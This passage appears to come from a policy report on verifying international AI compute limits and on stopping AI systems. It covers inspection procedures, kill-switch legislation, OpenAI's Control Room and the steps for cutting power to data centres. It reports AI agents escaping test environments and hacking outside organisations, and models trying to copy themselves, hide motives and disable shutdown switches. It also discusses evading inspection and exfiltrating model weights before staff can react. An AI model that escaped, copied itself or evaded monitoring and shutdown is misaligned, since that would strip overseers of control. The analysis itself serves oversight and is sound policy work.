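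The reply is convincing for a single computation, because designers can limit its output to one bit. It is much less convincing for inspections and interviews, because nobody can limit what an inspector notices inside a building to a pass or a fail. The six-layer system depends on both kinds of check. A treaty could reduce the conflict by using automated checks first and sending people only when those checks fail.

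Even without leaks, governments would have to decide how much error to tolerate. Opponents of a full nuclear test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar arguments about compute thresholds and recommends that the two sides test possible evasion methods together before their positions harden. A group of scientists spent two decades doing this before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a pace far too slow for AI.

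The American defence policy institute NIPP (2026) rejects the comparison with arms control more fundamentally. It regards AI as a general-purpose capability, not a type of weapon that inspectors can count and limit, and thinks the real competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to a treaty that claims to limit what AI can do. It is a weaker objection to a limit on training compute, since chips and electricity are measurable, but a country that shares NIPP's view might still refuse such a limit.

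### What the United States and China have discussed

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper published on 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers set out options for the two countries (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They see room for cooperation on risks that cross borders, and discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check and how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which vary in maturity. They say that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and industry. The paper supports starting joint work but does not claim that the two governments could verify a compute limit now.

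The official dialogue is at an earlier stage. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two governments had held their first talks on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and don't mention verification.

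In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That could help them agree on what a safety test should measure, but it wouldn't let either country check the other's training runs.

Even the incident channel lacks basic details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements didn't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other.

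Presidents Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's account of the meeting referred to keeping AI under human control but not to specific limits on military systems, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reported.

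Inspectors from a rival state would be asking for access that neither Chinese nor US law yet gives to independent evaluators at home. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that the rules give independent evaluators no continuing access while a company is developing a model. In the United States, such access is only a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

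### From an alarm to a ruling

An agreement would need a procedure for moving from an alarm to a decision. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence: asking for clarification, investigating a specific question, using more intrusive checks in a limited area, demanding a temporary pause and imposing partial penalties. The table arranges these ideas into five steps. Its times are illustrative because governments have not yet negotiated any.

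| Step | What happens | Possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The verifier describes the alarm and asks for an explanation. The operator must preserve its logs and checkpoints. | 1 day |
| Extra data | The operator supplies detailed readings, and the verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work. | 3 days |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit at short notice, count chips and interview staff. | 4 days |
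| Ruling | A panel agreed in advance decides what the evidence shows. | 3 days |
| Response | The parties apply the consequences set out in the agreement. | 1 day |

Most cases should end at the first or second step. In the example of 1,000 sites, the first test produces about 55 alarms, and a good second test reduces them to seven. Inspecting seven sites is far more practical than inspecting 55, and would expose fewer honest operators' secrets.

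The procedure takes 12 days, which may be too long. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes 29 days, so if an alarm came on the third day, the response would arrive when the run was about half finished. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes only three days, so the developer could finish the model and copy it before inspectors arrived. Daley likewise points out that late detection gives governments information but no warning.

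A temporary pause would help, but pausing every site that failed the first test would stop about 50 honest operators along with nearly all the violators. Waiting for a second, independent test would reduce the number of honest operators stopped to two or three. Pausing after the second test seems better, provided that the regulator can finish it within hours for the largest clusters. For those clusters, continuous monitoring or advance approval of training runs would be safer than relying on an investigation.

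The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for the third step. It allows short-notice challenge inspections at any site in any member state, with no right of refusal. But Scher notes that no state has ever requested one. If governments are reluctant to make the public accusation that a request implies, a compute agreement could also include random inspections, which wouldn't imply suspicion. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants to prevent abuse.

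The panel should be able to reach at least four conclusions: the operator has explained the alarm, it broke a reporting rule, it carried out a forbidden run, or the evidence is still unclear. The agreement could treat a refusal to hand over data or admit inspectors as a violation in itself. Otherwise an operator that had broken the rules could refuse and leave the panel with too little evidence for a ruling.

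The panel also has to decide who was responsible. A cloud company may not know what its customer did, and a government may not know about a company's violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to detect. If they report one promptly, the blame falls on the company or customer they report. Failing to report one suggests that they were involved.

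The response should depend on the ruling. For an unclear case or a minor breach, closer inspection may be enough. For a deliberate forbidden run, the other parties could suspend trade benefits, impose sanctions or stop following the limits. Dropping the limits would be the most dangerous choice, because it could restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Sanctions leave the chips running, so stopping the run requires either the operator's cooperation or the legal and technical means to shut the machines down.

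## Stopping AI systems by software and by government order

After a training run is ruled illegal, someone still has to stop the chips. Since mid-2026 politicians and AI companies have proposed several "kill switches" for AI, and OpenAI has one in daily use. The term covers quite different actions, however, and most of the proposals would stop people from using a model but not from training one.

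### Four meanings of "kill switch"

The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) defines the term as the ability to halt an AI system that has malfunctioned or gone off the rails. That leaves open what exactly halts. It could mean any of these:

| Action | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off users | Outside access to a model, for everyone or for chosen accounts | The model itself, the developer's own use of it, and all training |
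| Stopping a job | One piece of work, such as an evaluation or a training run | Other jobs on the same chips, and anything the job has already set going elsewhere |
| Isolating a network | Traffic between a site and the outside world, or between parts of a site | Any work the isolated chips can do alone, including training |
| Shutting down hardware | All work on the affected chips | Work at other sites; saved files also survive |

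None of these actions affects a copy of the model held somewhere else, which anyone with enough chips could run. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI now runs on phones, laptops and many separate networks, so somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down. The problem is most obvious with open models, whose developers publish the parameters. A developer that keeps its parameters private can shut down its model much more completely, as long as nobody has stolen the parameters.

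Cutting off users does almost nothing to enforce a limit on training. Stopping the training job enforces the limit directly, but the developer could later resume the run from a checkpoint, perhaps under another name. Cutting a site's network connections would disrupt a run shared by several sites, though a single large site that already held its training data could continue training. Shutting down the hardware is the most thorough option, but it also stops any lawful work on the same chips.

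### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that stops jobs, on 9 November 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. A job can continue for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order to stop it, according to the company's post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

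The system covers inference that OpenAI runs for research, including generating material for training, evaluating models and processing data. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the system already operates across the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it serves to customers.

The 35 seconds don't include the time a person or monitoring program takes to decide to intervene. In a separate account of its monitoring, OpenAI says staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning is a false alarm. A decision that took the full 30 minutes would last about 50 times as long as the stop. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

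Control Room withholds model output, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program requesting it may keep running. This should still halt reinforcement learning before long, because a model that can't generate attempts has nothing new to learn from. Pre-training doesn't depend on model output in this way, and OpenAI describes Control Room as covering inference, so there is no reason to assume that it could stop a large pre-training run.

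OpenAI built Control Room, operates it and decides when to use it. According to CIOL, the company has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how often it did so by mistake. The 35-second maximum is therefore the company's own claim. An outside inspector could test it fairly easily by requesting a stop at a random moment and timing how long it takes.

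### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order has led to the shutdown of a commercial AI service. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new Anthropic models. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model could find weaknesses in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

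The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. Later in June, the department lifted the controls and Anthropic restored the models. Roll Call doesn't report how many hours passed between the order and the suspension, the figure that would matter most in an emergency.

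Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. Identity checks like those proposed for cloud customers might have allowed a narrower cut-off. But Anthropic would have needed them in place before the order arrived, and an approved user could still have shared access with someone else.

The case shows that a government order can take a commercial model offline, at least when one cooperative company controls the service. It provides very little evidence about whether an order could stop training. The controls restricted access to finished models, and Anthropic must have kept the parameters, since it restored the models within weeks. Nothing in Roll Call's account suggests that the order affected Anthropic's training runs or shut down any of its chips. A developer determined to finish a forbidden run would also have much more reason to delay complying than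 a company that expected to restore its service.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill to give the government a dedicated shutdown power. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they say the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

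The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power, at current American cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others through an online service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

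The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions every year.

The $100 million condition is in effect a compute threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour, $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours, or about $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation, a little below California's threshold of $10^{26}$. At $1 an hour, it would buy twice as much. The revenue condition excludes developers that have not yet sold anything, however large their training runs.

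A covered company would need the technical ability to:

- stop inference on the model;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or mention training runs. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

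The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of the following would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- behaviour that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
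- loss of control, which the bill defines broadly as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through CISA's director and in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. It would have to do this "as soon as practicable", with no deadline in hours. The department would then check that the company had complied, for example by an audit or an on-site inspection.

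A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its general requirements and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions, including a shutdown order. A $20 million fine would equal about 15 days' income from the system for a company that only just met the revenue condition, but about three and a half hours' income for one earning $50 billion a year from its system. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to order compliance.

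The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind two recent incidents, but neither incident clearly meets its triggers. In June, researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Roll Call doesn't report that anyone used it to cause harm, so it isn't clear that a covered incident occurred. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Lawyers could argue about whether an evaluation still counts as structured testing once the agents have escaped it.

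Exceeding a compute limit doesn't trigger this power, so a regulator that proved a developer was carrying out a forbidden training run couldn't use it to stop the run unless one of the listed incidents had also occurred.

### The AI Emergency Button Act and California's order

The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to shut down a model to the company. Its Senate sponsor, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, said that anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, but the developer would be responsible for using it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September 2026, Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected and proposed a committee to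 study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could delay action.

Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on the same subject. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, it gave two state agencies until 16 November to advise whether the law should require a kill switch, with continuing independent checks that it works. The order itself didn't require companies to install anything. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required some developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

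The agencies' report recommended giving the state a shutdown power of its own. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed. The federal bill, by contrast, requires an incident to have happened already.

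CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the power is for cases where companies refuse to act. Large developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development and show that they could shut down their models in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Such a cap would come closer to controlling training than the shutdown powers do.

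| Measure | Who could order a shutdown | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House in July 2026; not law |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company itself | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate on 16 September; a House bill of the same name followed on 24 September; not law |
| California's executive order | Nobody | Signed on 18 September; the agencies reported on 16 November |
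| California's recommendations | State officials | Not binding; legislators could propose bills from 7 December |

Federal legislation doesn't look close. Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill before the November election. In mid-November, Newsom still described California as filling a gap left by Washington.

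None of these measures is known to require a physical switch in a data centre. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention data centres, electricity or chips, and a company could probably comply using software alone. Press accounts of Kennedy's bill and California's recommendations don't mention a physical switch either. In 2025, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, argued that software wasn't enough. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he says current safety work assumes people can still switch the AI off, and he calls for kill switches in the hardware too. Cutting off a site's electricity, or making chips stop when their authorisation expires, would need separate legal and technical arrangements.

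### Objections to a government shutdown power

Stopping a popular model also disrupts whatever depends on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could interrupt business processes overnight, and that a switch used too readily or without clear standards could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most because they are likely to depend on the same few models. In the Senate, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

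The federal bill partly addresses this objection. Under it, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and could make rules for moving services to a backup. Guccione advises businesses to list where they use AI and prepare fallback plans, and Barlet advises them to avoid relying on one provider. But an untested fallback is of little use, and an earlier model from the same company may not be a safe choice, since the June order stopped two of Anthropic's models together. Many businesses aren't ready to stop even their own AI. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

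The objection is much weaker when the target is a training run. Customers don't normally depend on a model that is still in training, so a pause mainly harms the developer. If the order is a mistake, the developer can resume from a checkpoint, having lost time and money but little of its work. This is a good reason to separate the power to stop training from the power to stop a service, and to require stronger evidence for stopping a service.

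A government could also abuse the power, for instance by punishing a company it disliked or taking a service offline before an election. The federal bill offers some protection by defining the triggers, requiring a proportionate response, making the department report each order to Congress and letting a court review it. But its definition of loss of control is so broad that it could cover fairly minor failures, and an official might easily use one as a pretext. The main protection would then be the rule that the response must be proportionate, which a court might not examine until after the company had complied. California's proposal is more cautious, because it requires evidence of a severe threat and makes officials lift the order afterwards.

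Kennedy's approach avoids this risk but leaves the decision with the company that would lose money by shutting its model down. The June order showed that the government can order a shutdown even without a dedicated power to do so. A law with clear conditions could make such orders more predictable, but under the federal bill, a government that wanted to avoid those conditions could still use export law.

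Outsiders or the model itself may attack the switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that researchers have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Engineers can design the switch so that its failure stops the work. OpenAI says that if Control Room becomes unavailable, its research systems refuse all requests for model output, so a model that disabled it would also cut itself off. But an outside attacker who brought down Control Room could halt all the research that depends on it. If a public service used the same design, such an attack would also affect its customers.

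A shutdown switch can't retrieve a copy of a model that has already been sent elsewhere, even if nobody can disable the switch. At 10 gigabits a second, a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send, less than half the time OpenAI's staff have to assess a warning. Stopping the job might not stop the transfer, because a program that has already begun sending the file needs no more output from the model. The operator would have to end that program or cut the connection. A permanent limit on outgoing traffic would give the operator more time to react.

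Reporting deadlines are much too long to prevent such a copy. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California's report recommends cutting the state's existing 15-day limit to 48 hours, which would at least give investigators a better chance of tracing the copy before it spread further.

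## Cutting the power to a data centre

Cutting the electricity stops any job on any chip, whereas a software switch works only if the developer has installed it and is willing to use it. But large data centres have batteries and generators that keep them running when the grid fails, so stopping the chips means disconnecting those as well as the grid.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity goes from the site's substation to the *switchgear*, cabinets of large circuit breakers that divide power among parts of the site and can switch them from the grid to backup generators. It then goes to the *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS), which stores enough energy to cover short interruptions. Distribution units split the supply into smaller circuits for rows or racks, and power supplies in the racks convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips use. Many racks have two separate feeds,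 so that one can fail without stopping the servers.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes three common UPS designs:

| Design | Source of backup energy | Return to the grid after a brief disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | A battery bank that serves part of the building | Automatic |
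| Rack-level | Small batteries in the racks | Automatic |
| Rotary | A spinning flywheel, until a diesel engine takes over | Usually by hand |

A centralised battery unit typically supplies 2 to 5 megawatts, and a rack-level unit supplies 3 to 4 kilowatts. At a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, someone would have to disconnect 20 to 50 centralised units or at least 25,000 rack-level ones.

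If someone opens the breaker on the grid connection, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the site running until the generators start. The generators can then power it until their fuel runs out. With full backup and two days' fuel, a site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation could still do about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than two-thirds of the EU threshold.

If a data centre were disconnected from the grid and had too few generators for its full load, many of its chips would stop when the batteries ran down. Disconnection might not interrupt the main supply of a site with its own gas turbines.

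### An orderly shutdown

A regulator will usually want to stop the AI chips while preserving the evidence and keeping the rest of the building running. One reasonable sequence is:

1. **Stop the jobs.** The operator halts the training run and saves a final checkpoint, which inspectors can seal as evidence. Power use falls before anyone touches a breaker.
2. **Isolate the network.** Technicians disconnect the outside links so that nobody can copy the model to another site.
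3. **Disconnect the AI racks.** Electricians open the breakers in the distribution units, on both feeds. These breakers sit between a centralised UPS and the racks, so its batteries can no longer supply the chips. Racks with their own batteries need a separate switch-off.
4. **Block backup generation.** Staff disable the generators' automatic start and open their breakers.
5. **Isolate the batteries.** Electricians open the breakers between the batteries and the UPS. The batteries stay charged, so this is a job for trained staff.
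6. **Manage the cooling.** Pumps and fans keep running until the AI equipment has cooled, and for as long as other equipment needs them.
7. **Lock the breakers.** The operator and the inspector each fit a padlock, so neither can restore power alone.
8. **Confirm.** Inspectors check that the AI circuits are dead and start monitoring them.

Electricians already use padlocks in this way to protect people working on a machine, and one breaker can hold several people's locks. If the main danger is that someone will copy the model, disconnecting the network should come first, even if the job then stops less cleanly.

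Opening the main grid breaker first would only switch the site to backup power. Turning off the cooling first would be worse, because the chips could overheat and damage other equipment before they shut themselves down.

The operator's own staff would normally do most of this work, since they know the wiring. If they refused, the regulator would need its own electricians and up-to-date diagrams showing which breaker feeds which rack. It would be sensible to require those diagrams before a dispute begins.

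### Emergency power-off buttons

An emergency power-off button is faster and much cruder. In the United States, Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most states adopt, covers computer rooms. It calls for a control that disconnects all the electronic equipment in a room or zone, and its cooling. If the room contains an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the control must also disconnect the batteries from the equipment. The shutdown protects firefighters from live circuits and stops fans from spreading smoke.

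The code requires that authorised staff and emergency crews can easily reach the control in a fire. Not every data centre has one, because designers can follow the ordinary wiring rules instead of Article 645, which allows simpler wiring in return for such safety features. Some critical sites can also replace the control with an approved shutdown procedure if, among other conditions, they always have qualified staff available.

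Operators fear these buttons because one mistaken press cuts power to a whole room. A visitor may mistake the button for a door release, and a wiring fault can also cut the power. The servers shut down without saving their work, and restarting them can take hours. Operators often fit covers or alarms to prevent accidents.

For a regulator, the button's main advantage over the grid breaker is that it can also cut off the batteries. Pressing it in one room might stall a training run that spans several rooms, because the chips work in lockstep. But the developer could resume the run on the remaining chips, and a large site may have many such rooms.

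### What a sudden shutdown does to the grid

Power stations have to generate almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at each moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the surplus makes the generators spin slightly faster, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). Voltage also rises, because the lines are carrying less power.

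Data centres in northern Virginia were accidentally disconnected from the grid on 10 July 2024. According to NERC's review, a lightning arrester, a device that protects against voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's automatic controls tried several times to reconnect it, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. In each dip, the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds.

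Many data centres had controls that counted the voltage dips and switched to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off it for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres. Their own equipment had moved them to backup power, though the electricity company hadn't disconnected any of them, and it would do the same if a regulator opened the grid breaker.

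The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to return to normal. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which support the voltage when demand is high. NERC found that neither change had endangered the grid. But planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not of so much demand. Generators already running at their minimum output also can't reduce it further to absorb a surplus, according to POWER Magazine.

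A larger event followed in the same region on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on a 230-kilovolt line. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., said 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid first. The resulting high voltage then caused another 1,099 megawatts to drop off. PJM's estimates of the total range from 3,800 to nearly 3,900 megawatts, slightly less than the two waves combined. That was almost 4% of the demand on its system. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and NERC allows 30.

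If a government ordered several sites to shut down at once, the effects could be similar, including a second wave at data centres that the order didn't cover. Five 300-megawatt sites in one area would match the size of the 2024 event. The government could largely avoid the problem by warning the grid operator and reducing power in stages. Spreading a 1,500-megawatt reduction over half an hour would lower demand by only 50 megawatts a minute. Restarting the sites would need the same care, because a sudden return of demand also unbalances the grid.

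US regulators are now writing rules to prevent these mass disconnections. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The standards would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

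NERC's first standards won't cover *ride-through*, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM (2026) has proposed its own ride-through requirements, which would apply from 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply. Such rules would make a deliberate shutdown safer, because neighbouring data centres would be less likely to disconnect too.

### What grid operators can already do

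Grid operators can order cuts in demand during an emergency, and Texas has written rules for large electricity users into law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, usually called SB 6, passed in 2025 and created several measures:

| Measure | Who it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cuts | Customers connected at transmission voltage after 2025, except some critical industrial and gas sites | During controlled blackouts |
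| An order to use backup power or cut demand | Large customers, normally above 75 megawatts, whose backup can meet at least half their demand | After the grid operator has used nearly all the reserves it can buy |
| Paid cuts | Volunteers of at least 75 megawatts | With at least 24 hours' notice of an expected emergency |

Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes the compulsory measure as a "kill switch" that lets the grid operator disconnect data centres remotely. Utility Dive says the measure lets electricity companies disconnect large users and makes shutoff equipment a condition of connection. The Act itself is less specific. It requires each electricity company to have a procedure for cutting a large customer's demand, with any necessary equipment installed before the customer connects. It tells the company to coordinate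 the cut with the customer where feasible, and doesn't mention remote control.

An AI regulator couldn't use these measures to enforce a training limit, since they apply only when the grid is short of power. They might not stop the chips either, because the second measure expressly allows a data centre to keep running on its own generators, and the Act doesn't forbid this during a compulsory cut. Switching to diesel generators relieves the grid as much as shutting down does.

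PJM has less control over which customers lose power. In October 2026 FERC rejected PJM's plan to let large new users connect without matching generation if they agreed to have their power cut ahead of emergencies. FERC said the plan would intrude on the states' control of retail rates, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. As a result, PJM can't single out data centres to lose power first, as FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* explains, and state officials decide the order.

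FERC approved a register of users that need 50 megawatts or more, which lists their locations and planned growth. A compute regulator could use it to help find sites. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that six regional grid operators, including PJM, have since proposed new rules for large users, which differ in their approach to cutting those users' supply.

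Newer guidance from NERC could help a regulator prepare for a shutdown. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued in May, recommends that grid operators set up direct communication with data centres and send them instructions to prevent emergencies. It also advises planners to:

- record what each site is for, if necessary with percentages for uses such as AI training and inference;
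- review a site again if its use changes significantly, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training;
- collect details of its batteries, backup generation and fastest expected changes in power use;
- test new sites at full load and no load where possible.

Electricity companies don't have to follow this advice, and the site's owner supplies much of the information. But a regulator could add a rehearsed shutdown to the tests and compare the declared use with its own monitoring data.

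An AI cluster can also use less power on request without disconnecting anything. In a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025, software from Emerald AI cut the power draw of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours during high demand on the local grid. It slowed or paused jobs that could tolerate a delay and protected more urgent ones. The trial is good evidence that a willing operator can respond to an outside request without losing its work, but it was small and cut power by far less than a shutdown would. If speed fell in proportion to power, a permanent 25% cut would lengthen a 29-day training run to 39 days.

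### Confirming that the chips stay off

Barnett suggests that if rival states don't trust any way of monitoring chips in use, they could, as a last resort, power the chips off or physically disconnect them and let each other's inspectors check. This avoids most of the difficulties of verifying declared work, because both sides can examine an open breaker or an unplugged cable without seeing code or network traffic or trusting a chip's signature.

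However, the monitoring has to be continuous. At 40% utilisation, a site with 200,000 H100s could do $10^{24}$ FLOP in three and a half hours, so a monthly visit would be weak evidence that no run of that size had taken place.

Power readings are the most direct evidence that AI chips are off, but the position of the meter matters. A site with its AI chips off still needs electricity for lighting, security and perhaps stored data. If inspectors allowed 2 megawatts for this at the main meter, the operator could instead use it to run about 1,300 H100s, which could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 22 days. A meter on the grid connection would also miss electricity generated on site. Inspectors should therefore meter the circuits that feed the AI racks, where any reading above zero needs an explanation. They should also check inside any racks that have their own batteries.

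Thermal images from a drone or satellite provide separate evidence, because the cooling equipment of a large working site is warmer than its surroundings. They are best for detecting that a whole site has restarted. A thousand chips in a huge building might not stand out, especially if other equipment is still running.

Inspectors can also seal the breakers, generator controls and battery cabinets, but they may not discover a broken seal until their next visit. Cameras with a live connection can alert them within minutes. Inspectors would have to visit if a camera lost its signal, since the cause could be a fault or tampering.

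Remote location checks don't work on chips without power, so inspectors also need cameras at the exits and regular server counts to make sure nobody moves the chips to another site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

A slow restart is another safeguard. Cutting off a padlock and closing a breaker takes minutes. If the parties instead removed the power cables from all 25,000 servers at the 200,000-chip site, and each server took five minutes to reconnect, 50 technicians would need about 42 hours. Inspectors would have time to notice, and other governments could start to respond before the site was fully working again.

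### Shared buildings and interrupted services

Many data centres house equipment for several companies, so cutting the power to the whole building could stop a bank's payment system along with an illegal training run. Disconnecting individual racks avoids this if the building's electrical diagrams are accurate. Where tenants share an uninterruptible power supply, electricians have to leave its batteries connected and lock off the breakers that supply the AI racks instead. The cooling may have to stay on too, and heat from the other tenants' equipment makes thermal images weaker proof that the AI chips are off.

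Even a data centre with a single owner may serve users and train models at the same time. If it used four times as much compute for inference as for training, the ratio cited earlier for AI computing, a complete shutdown would mostly interrupt inference. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle H100s would cost $4.8 million a day in lost rent. Businesses that relied on the models could lose much more.

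Barnett regards this lost inference as the main economic cost of powering chips off. His preferred rules would stop dangerous training but let people keep using existing models, which requires monitoring that all sides trust. They have to give up more useful work the less they trust it. A compromise would be to disconnect most of a site's racks and leave small, separately monitored groups running for inference.

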